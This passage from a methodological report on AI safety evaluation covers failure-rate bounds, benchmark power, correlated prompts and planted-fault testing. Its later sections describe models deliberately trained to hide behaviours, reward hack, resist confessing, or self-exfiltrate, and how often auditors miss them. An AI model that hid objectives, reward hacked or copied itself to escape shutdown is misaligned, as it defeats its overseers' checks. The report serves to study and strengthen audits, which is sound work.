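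*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. After 520 trials with no failures, someone who had considered every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of 0.19% on average, a third of the limit. With the Jeffreys prior, another common default, the average would be 0.10%. The article therefore recommends stating what is already known about the risk and using the full range of uncertainty. Prior knowledge about AI failures is often thin and contested, so the limit is still worth reporting.

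Tuyl and colleagues also object to treating three as a reasonable maximum number of failures in a future run. If we assume all failure rates were equally likely before the first run, a second run of the same length has about a 50% chance of containing at least one failure and a 6% chance of containing more than three.

### When the grader misses failures

A clean run limits the rate of flagged failures. If the grader catches 60% of real failures, the flagged rate is 0.6*p*, so the limit on *p* for 520 trials is

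0.57% / 0.6 = 0.96%.

The sensitivity is an estimate. If it was measured on 100 labelled failures, the true value could easily be near 52%, in which case the limit would be 1.1%. For a crash check that catches only 26% of bad security patches, the limit would be 2.2%.

False fails can't make this limit too low, because they only make a clean run less likely. But a grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 of 520 sound replies on average, and its chance of flagging none is less than 1 in 30,000. An evaluator who gets no flags in a run like this should first check whether the grader was working.

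### How much a clean run should change an opinion

The upper limit doesn't show how far a clean run should move someone who already has a view. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio. The calculation compares two fixed hypotheses: an elevated failure rate *p*, and an acceptable rate that is usually half of *p*. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

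With 520 prompts and a choice between 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Even odds that the model has the higher rate would fall only to 0.77 to 1, or a 44% chance. For small *p*, the ratio is close to e<sup>−*np*/2</sup>, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to produce the same change. Kaur gives these sample sizes:

| What the clean run should do | *p* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
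|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row corresponds to the rule of three. Its sample sizes come from the chance that a flawed model passes cleanly, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability:

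| Failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A run with no observed failures is good evidence against common failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would complete the whole set without a failure only about once in 190 runs. A clean run also lowers the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 14. Kaur argues that critics who call safety benchmarks close to worthless overlook this, and the argument is sound for failures this common.

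Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. For any failure rate below about 1 in 72,000, a run of that size with no observed failures reduces the odds that the model has that rate by less than half. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures. For a danger that rare, developers would need other evidence, since a larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't be practical.

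The failure rates in both tables are rates of flagged failures, so a better grader reduces the number of prompts needed. With 60% sensitivity, a model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 is flagged on only 0.6 in 100, and the number of prompts needed rises from 299 to 498. A more effective way of provoking the failure helps even more. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, it gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

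#### The assumptions

Kaur's article is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Anyone can check the sample sizes with a calculator, but they assume that the trials are independent and that the true failure rate is one of two fixed values Kaur picked.

The third, the acceptable rate, affects how many prompts are needed. If it were a tenth of the elevated rate instead of half, dividing the odds by 10 at *p* = 1 in 100 would take 255 prompts instead of 458. Whether a benchmark looks adequate can therefore depend on how much safer the acceptable model is assumed to be. The upper limit from the rule of three doesn't require choosing an acceptable rate, so it is the better figure to publish when people disagree about what is acceptable.

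### One failure against a clean run

It seems natural that one harmful reply should count for more than hundreds of harmless ones. Kaur finds that this holds only for rare failures. With 520 prompts, and again comparing a failure rate with half that rate, the two results change the odds of the higher rate as follows:

| Higher failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divides by 14 | divides by 6.8 |
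| 0.5% | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divides by 1.3 | multiplies by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.9 |

A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. At that rate, a clean run divides the odds in favor of the higher rate by 1.4, and one failure multiplies them by 1.4. Below 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. Above about 0.27%, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. For example, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests a rate below 1%.

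The crossing point is roughly ln 2 / *n*, so it falls as the test grows. With 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million. It also depends on the hypotheses. One failure can at most double the odds here, because the higher rate is only twice the lower one. If the acceptable model were ten times safer, the crossing point for 520 prompts would be about 0.25%.

All of this concerns how often a model fails. On whether it can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon, Kaur notes that one reproduced example is far stronger evidence than any clean run. If the chance of a false alarm is 1%, such an example can multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 100. A clean run barely changes those odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would very likely have a clean run too.

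### Statistical power and the public suites

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Kaur simulated comparisons in which the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, using the sizes of eight public test suites. None of the suites had 80% power to detect the difference. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). So a developer who had halved the failure rate would usually fail to show it with any of the first three. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,680 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. When the old model fails on 8% of prompts, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving.

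These figures reflect the suites' sizes and don't measure their quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all eight, although XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A suite with low power to compare two models can still set a useful limit on one model's failure rate. AdvBench would very probably reveal at least one failure in a model that fails 1% of the time, even though it can seldom confirm that the rate has halved.

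Part of the shortfall comes from treating the two runs as unrelated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each item. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one item) / (difference to detect)².

If the old and new models' results are unrelated, the variance in Kaur's case is about 0.0149, and the formula again gives 4,670 prompts. If the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, the variance falls to about 0.0050, and 1,560 prompts are enough. That is the most favourable case, but two versions of one model probably share many weaknesses, so pairing should usually help.

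### Prompts that resemble each other

Test writers often write many prompts by filling in one template or paraphrasing one request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 25 paraphrases of one request provide less evidence than 25 unrelated prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. For groups of *m* similar items it is approximately

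design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if items in a group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if every item in a group has the same result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Even weak correlation has a large effect. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. Using 147 in the exact formula would raise the upper limit after a run with no observed failures from 0.6% to 2.0%. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. For 20 groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1, that model gives a limit of 1.2%, which is lower than the rough estimate but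 twice the limit calculated by ignoring the groups.

Measured correlations vary enormously:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, generates its questions from rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average ρ is 0.896, the design effect about 40, and the effective sample size about 130. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 7.5.
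- *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four models. With ρ at 0.258, the 2,400 answers were worth 407.
- In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. The ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. However many times a model repeats its judgement, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

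#### Four prompts out of 328

According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that draw such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response can't be calculated.

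A user receives one response, so the share of harmful responses is more relevant to a deployment decision. If the testers counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the failures were not spread at random.

The same ambiguity would affect a run with no observed failures. If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, the upper limit on the response failure rate would be 0.18% assuming the responses were independent, and 0.91% assuming all five responses to a prompt always agreed. The gap is even larger in manual red-teaming. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the messages depend on each other. In a preliminary review of nine developers'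 disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials, and none that gave information on correlation.

#### Clustered standard errors and what followed

Miller, who works at Anthropic, proposed a correction that uses the evaluation's own results. Write *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for the score on item *i* and *s̄* for the average score. The clustered standard error is the square root of

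(ordinary standard error)² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> − *s̄*),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, Miller found a clustered error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

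Some safety researchers have adopted the method. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, expands 60 original requests to 600 and runs each ten times. It averages the ten runs for each request, groups the requests by the original they came from, and reports both ordinary and clustered intervals.

Bowyer and colleagues found that, in simulations with up to 100 questions, clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every sample size. The clustered standard error formula fails for a run with no failures, because every score equals the average and the formula gives zero. Such a run contains no information about how failures cluster, so the correlation has to come from another source.

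Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can supply the needed correlation. In one experiment, a small language model answered sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the same data raised this coverage to 85%, and widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation from 15 other questions raised it to at least 93%.

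The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects estimated the score about as precisely as 26 chosen at random. Qiu used the results of ten earlier AI systems to predict, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary in that case. The method was less successful when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time under that rule.

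A safety evaluator could similarly borrow a correlation from an older model that failed more often. This is a sensible starting point, but Qiu's tests used scores with plenty of failures. Rare failures may be more concentrated, for example if one unusual template causes nearly all of them, so the evaluator should also calculate the limit for a higher correlation.

### Counting only the checks that ran

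A test can also show no failures because part of it did not run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that controlled whether a new version of a monitoring system could be released. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, but one section had run neither of its two false-alarm checks, and another had run only six of its eight consistency checks. Builds kept passing for about two weeks.

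The cause was a database that nobody had set up in the test environment. Checks that needed it raised errors, and the gate recorded them as unavailable. The gate then counted violations among the checks that had produced results and passed the build if it found none. With no results, there were no violations to count, so the build passed. A second rule combined the results into a single true-or-false value and blocked the release only if that value was false. When nothing had run, the rule returned a marker for "no answer" instead of false, so the release went ahead.

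Jeon added a third verdict to the gate, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate now also uses the list of defined checks to calculate how many should run, and compares that number with how many did. The next build failed immediately, with the same six of eight checks that had been passing before. Jeon wrote eleven tests for the new rule, and six of them failed on the old code. One lesson was to test any such gate with an input on which every check fails, because this fault never shows up when everything works.

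Jeon is an independent researcher writing about an anonymised private system, so outsiders can't inspect the original gate. The article describes eight similar cases but doesn't record how many systems Jeon examined, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the logic is easy to reproduce, and an AI evaluation could contain it without anyone noticing. If a connection error returns an empty reply, a grader that looks for harmful text will find none and pass the item.

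If 120 of 520 prompts end in errors, only 400 completed without a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 0.75%. The higher limit still assumes that the errors are unrelated to the model's behaviour. If long, elaborate attacks time out, the 400 completed prompts are the easier ones, and the limit applies only to prompts like them.

A full count still doesn't establish that the checks can detect anything. After the repair, Jeon's gate printed whether each detector found what it was supposed to find, but its verdict didn't depend on this. Separate work later showed that one detector triggered by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would have passed it.

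## Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

An evaluation can complete all its checks and still miss a serious flaw. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to run the evaluation on systems that have the flaw and count how many it misses.

The evaluator mixes systems that have a known flaw (positive controls) with systems known to be sound (negative controls), hides from the auditors which is which, and calculates the sensitivity and the false fail rate from their verdicts. The auditors have to work blind because someone who knows that a model has a hidden flaw will keep looking until they find something.

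### Mutation testing in software

Programmers use the same idea to check their unit tests. A mutation testing tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a < changed to > or a deleted statement. The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and a mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails.

*Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns *a* if *a* < *b*, and otherwise returns *b*. The only test checks that the function returns 1 when given 1 and 2. The notes describe three mutants:

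- One replaces < with >. It returns 2, so the test kills it.
- One deletes the comparison and always returns *b*. It also returns 2, so the test kills it.
- One replaces < with ≤. This changes the result only when the numbers are equal, and then either one is correct, so no test can kill it.

The last is an equivalent mutant, which differs from the original in its code but not in its behaviour. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) gives the usual definition of the mutation score:

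mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The test above scores 2/2, or 100%. It would score 67% if nobody noticed that the third mutant was equivalent. The score also depends on other conventions, such as whether to count mutants in code that no test ran. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score is 26% with those mutants and 41% without them.

A mutation score measures sensitivity only to the kinds of fault that the tool can plant. The test in the example has a perfect mutation score but misses an obvious bug. A function that always returned *a* would pass, because the smaller number comes first in the test.

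#### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the real faults, tests that caught the fault also caught more mutants than tests that missed it, after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. Some of the remaining faults had no counterpart among the usual mutants, for example because fixing them required a different algorithm.

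A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, also looked at how many tests failed and why. Only about 10% of its 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, although 51% of the 144 real faults had at least one such mutant. Most mutants therefore don't resemble any real fault, but a large set of them includes close matches for about half of the real faults.

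The main criticism of mutation scores is that larger test suites kill more mutants and catch more real faults, so the two numbers can rise together even if one is a poor predictor of the other. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only weak correlations. However, among suites of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones.

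The two findings are compatible. Raising the mutation score tends to improve a test suite, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that the suite will catch 80% of real faults. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more and better tests. They also examined past high-priority bugs and concluded that, when developers introduced these bugs, mutation testing would have warned them about gaps in their tests.

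This suggests that planted faults are more reliable for comparing two AI evaluations or finding an evaluation's weak spots than for predicting what share of natural flaws an evaluation will catch.

### Planting faults for AI graders and test suites

Mutants are useful for checking a grader when people can't agree on the right answer. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) studied language models that review class diagrams, which chart the concepts in a software system and the relations between them. Experts often disagree about whether a diagram is good. Two of four annotators reviewed each of 428 problems that the graders had reported, and their initial labels matched only 65% of the time.

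It is much easier to agree that a diagram has become worse. Delcourt and colleagues defined 11 ways to damage a diagram, such as removing a class that the written description requires, and counted how often each grader detected the damage. The graders were three language models, each tried with two prompts. Of these six combinations, the ones that detected damage more often were largely the ones rated better in the manual assessment.

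The method has two weaknesses that also apply to other graders. If the original diagram already contained an unnecessary class, removing it would repair a fault instead of planting one. And a grader that listed every conceivable problem would catch every mutant. The manual assessment could expose such a grader because it measured the share of reported problems that were valid, which was 64% for the best model and 32% for the worst.

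Researchers can also plant faults in an AI agent to check the test suite that will evaluate it. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) wrote 25 faults for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. In one, the agent's instructions give a reporting threshold of $15,000 instead of the required $10,000. They then ran 180 test suites written by three language models. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, also served as the faulty agent and as the judge of whether each suite exposed each fault.

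Depending on which model wrote them, the suites exposed 95% to 98% of the faults in which the agent ignored a regulation, but only 17% to 28% of the faults that made it vulnerable to manipulation.

Reading the tests was a poor way to estimate how many faults they would catch. Claude Sonnet 4 read the scenarios in suites it had written and predicted that they would expose 67% of the manipulation faults. The scenarios exposed 20% when the researchers ran them. Many involved the weakness but did not trigger it.

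Luong and Sanyal planted five faults in each agent at once and didn't run the same tests on an unmodified agent. They acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of a planted fault from ordinary mistakes or from the other four faults. An unmodified agent might have failed to mention some regulations too, in which case part of the 95% to 98% would be false fails. Seven of the 25 fault descriptions also misstate the rule they describe.

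### Why the sound systems matter

A test of flawed systems alone can't show how much a pass is worth. Kaur, whose two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns illustrated this earlier, measures the evidence in bits. One bit halves the odds that the system has the flaw. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that a campaign makes a flawed system misbehave and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that it makes an acceptable one misbehave, then Kaur gives the evidence from *n* campaigns that find nothing as

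*n* × log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)].

In this report's terms, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the campaign's sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> is its false fail rate. The formula requires each campaign to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed.

| Sensitivity | False fail rate | Campaigns that find nothing | Evidence | Odds of a flaw divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
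| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

The sensitivity is the same in every row, but one clean result from the first procedure is stronger evidence than five from the second, and the third provides no evidence however many times someone repeats it. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to estimate. The false fail rate is harder to estimate than the sensitivity because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable. If that isn't possible, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on the false fail rate, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

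Error rates estimated from a small number of controls are very uncertain. Suppose auditors flag 9 of 10 flawed models and 1 of 10 sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. But the 95% interval is 55% to nearly 100% for the sensitivity and almost 0% to 45% for the false fail rate. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, the likelihood ratio is 0.80, so a pass provides very little evidence that a model is sound.

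*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) shows how sound cases can expose a bad auditor. It describes artificial cases for testing AI agents that check banks' credit-scoring models. Some cases contain planted faults, two are sound, and several contain decoys, which are visible but harmless differences. Four deliberately poor strategies each found three of the five faults and handled four of the six cases correctly, but one of them reported false defects in both sound cases and raised false alarms on 9 of the 14 decoys. The strategies were simple scripts, so this tests the scoring method and not any real agent.

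#### Checking that the flaw took hold

Planting a flaw in a language model usually means training it on examples, and the training may not have the intended effect. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

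In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained some versions of a smaller model on insecure code and others on course material. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the course-material versions 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. An evaluator who used the first group as positive controls and the second as negative controls, without measuring either, would have had them roughly the wrong way round. A positive control that is no more misaligned than the negative controls is the counterpart of an equivalent mutant, and evaluators need to find and exclude it before they count detections.

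### The auditing game and AuditBench

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The teams worked blind, and three of the four found the objective.

Three out of four is a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result gives some information about how teams differ but very little about how detection varies between flaws. Such games are hard to repeat because they need skilled people who don't already know the answer.

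Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or reserving praise for people who work at Anthropic.

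The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words). It must then name up to ten candidate behaviours. A language model counts the audit as successful if any of them matches the planted one. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
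| Chat, with the model's activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, with results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, with a helper model that supplies many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, with a helper model that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, with a helper model that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

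Without the helper, the agent had to operate the last three tools by itself, and its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. A tool's sensitivity when an expert uses it may therefore be a poor guide to the sensitivity of an audit that includes it.

The average also hides large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With the Petri results, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Neither set of tools was better for both behaviours, which is a reason to use several.

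Each set of tools had 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours. If half of the variance in success came from differences between behaviours, the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 18 points, rather than the 3 or so that 896 independent runs would give. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than this margin suggests, because every tool was tested on the same models.

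#### Differences by training method

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 40,000 invented documents describing the model behaving that way, and the rest on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess by showing it answers that revealed nothing, and for some models they also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

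Without this last step, many audits would have been trivial. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post about the benchmark that before it, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The training with penalties reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

Audit success depended heavily on the combination of training data and penalties. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents without penalties, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with penalties. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Since its overall success rate with that tool was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

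The same auditor with the same tool can have a sensitivity of 87% or 31%, depending on the training method used to plant the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which method best imitates the flaws of future models, and they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model. I think the lowest of these figures is the most useful to report, because a developer could otherwise choose the training method that makes its audit look best.

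#### No sound models, no false fail rate

The main AuditBench results come entirely from models with a planted behaviour, so they provide no false fail rate, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is unknown. The best tool had a sensitivity of 58.0%. If it never flagged a sound model, that ratio would be 0.42. If it flagged 30% of sound models, the ratio would be 0.60. If it flagged 58% of them, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would be no evidence that a model is sound.

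The benchmark's rules also make a false fail rate hard to define. The agent has to list candidate behaviours at the end of every audit, so it never concludes that a model is sound. If any listed behaviour counted as a flag, the agent would probably flag every model. This doesn't matter in the benchmark, where the researchers know the right answer and can ignore the other nine guesses, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which guesses to ignore.

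Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be common. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating it. The original Llama model may also have odd habits of its own, which an agent could report correctly and get no credit for. Researchers could use AuditBench to measure both error rates if they added untouched models and models with harmless training, and let the agent answer that it found nothing.

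### What developers report about their audits

Kaur complains that almost no laboratory publishes the detection rate on its flawed reference models, but gives no count, so it is unclear how many system cards from 2026 include this rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives detailed audit results without it. The report covers automated audits for four dangerous behaviours, including unauthorised persistence and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to another computer. An auditor based on Petri tests each model 20 times over several scenarios for each behaviour. A grader scores the results from 1 to 10, and the report gives the share that score 7 or above.

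This share, the elicitation rate, describes how the tested model behaved. It doesn't measure how often the same audit would detect a model that was disposed to copy itself. In the report's self-exfiltration scenario, for example, several comparison models got the best possible score because they never identified that an approaching shutdown would interrupt their work. They had no reason to copy themselves, so the scenario didn't test whether they were willing to.

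A positive control would need to be both able to notice the shutdown and willing to escape it. If an audit has been checked only on weak models, its performance on strong ones is unknown. A scenario that produced no misbehaviour in this generation of models might produce it in the next, even if the models' aims stay the same.

### Detection curves

Evaluators could plot the probability of detecting a failure against how often it occurs, as inspectors plot the probability of detecting a crack against its size.

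Suppose an evaluator trains several versions of a model to flatter users, from a version that does so in 2% of its replies to one that does so in 50%. Each version takes a test of 100 prompts. The grader catches 60% of the flattering replies and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, and the evaluator calls a model sycophantic if it gets at least five flags. With independent replies, the detection curve is

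| Share of replies that flatter | Chance that the evaluation flags the model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 99.9% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

The test has a 90% chance of detecting a model that flatters in 10% of its replies, so we take 10% as the detection limit. An evaluator who tested only the model that flatters most often would report a sensitivity of almost 100%, even though the test misses nearly half of the models that flatter in 5% of their replies.

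The same calculation can show what an existing threshold detects. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) asks a model 72 questions at intervals during its training and calls the model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. The paper sets this threshold between the noise from an ordinary model, about 1.4%, and the point at which misalignment becomes noticeable, about 8%.

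If all 72 answers are usable, a model crosses the threshold when at least five are misaligned. The threshold rarely produces false alarms, but a single check catches only about 69% of models with a true rate of 8%, which are just misaligned enough for people to notice. The detection rate reaches 95% only when the true rate is about 12%.

Both of these curves are calculated on the assumption that the flaw appears in the test as often as it does elsewhere. A measured curve wouldn't need that assumption, because the evaluator would count how many audits of each version succeeded. Nobody seems to have published a measured curve for an alignment evaluation, but the methods needed to produce one exist. Nadaf took a model without any harmful training and pushed its internal activations towards a reckless persona. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the push, up to 45.4%. Blind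 audits of the same model at each strength would produce a detection curve.

AuditBench could supply a rougher curve. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each of the 56 models showed its planted behaviour in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. They have released the models, so anyone could plot audit success against that frequency. But the curve would be hard to interpret because the behaviours also differ in kind, and an auditor may find rare flattery more easily than frequent political bias.

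### When an evaluation catches every planted fault

Ahmadi Achachlouei's article also shows that a perfect score does not rule out defects. Earlier versions of its test cases and scoring software passed all their own checks (15 of 15, then 41 of 41, then 62 of 62), yet design reviews found nine defects across those versions. In one, the comparison program never ran the software it was supposed to check, so every comparison passed. In another, the miss rate calculation left out missing and invalid answers.

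Ahmadi Achachlouei then made 16 mutants that recreate the nine defects. The current checks reject all 16, for a mutation score of 100%, but three had survived until the author wrote new checks aimed at them. The article therefore describes the result as regression evidence, meaning that the old defects can't come back unnoticed, and not as a measure of how well the checks detect new ones.

In a further experiment, the author added hints that gave away the right answer, such as a mention of a "superseded parameter table", in three different wordings. None of the 64 current checks caught any of the three. The true sensitivity to this kind of defect was therefore close to zero, even though the mutation score was perfect.

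Evaluators who improve an evaluation until it catches every planted flaw are in the same position. To measure its sensitivity afterwards, they need flaws they did not use to improve it, ideally planted by somebody else. AuditBench only partly meets this condition. The researchers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and their published figures for individual behaviours include those 12. The success rates might be somewhat lower on behaviours the researchers had never seen.

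### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They trained one narrow behaviour directly into each model, and Minder and colleagues (2025) found that such training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that researchers can read. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. If so, the success rates in AuditBench are too high, at least for tools that examine a model's internals.

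Those tools did not perform well even with this possible advantage. On models trained on documents and without penalties, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties, they lowered it by three to four points. Readable traces therefore can't explain most of the agent's successes. These results don't refute the objection, though, because the agent may have used the tools badly.

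In software, however, Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while mutants made by a tool resembled real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) notes that hand-planted faults can therefore lead testers to underestimate how many real faults a test suite will catch. People who plant faults to challenge a test may well choose subtle ones. The penalties in AuditBench are also meant to challenge the test, and some natural flaws will be easier to find than one that a model was carefully trained to hide.

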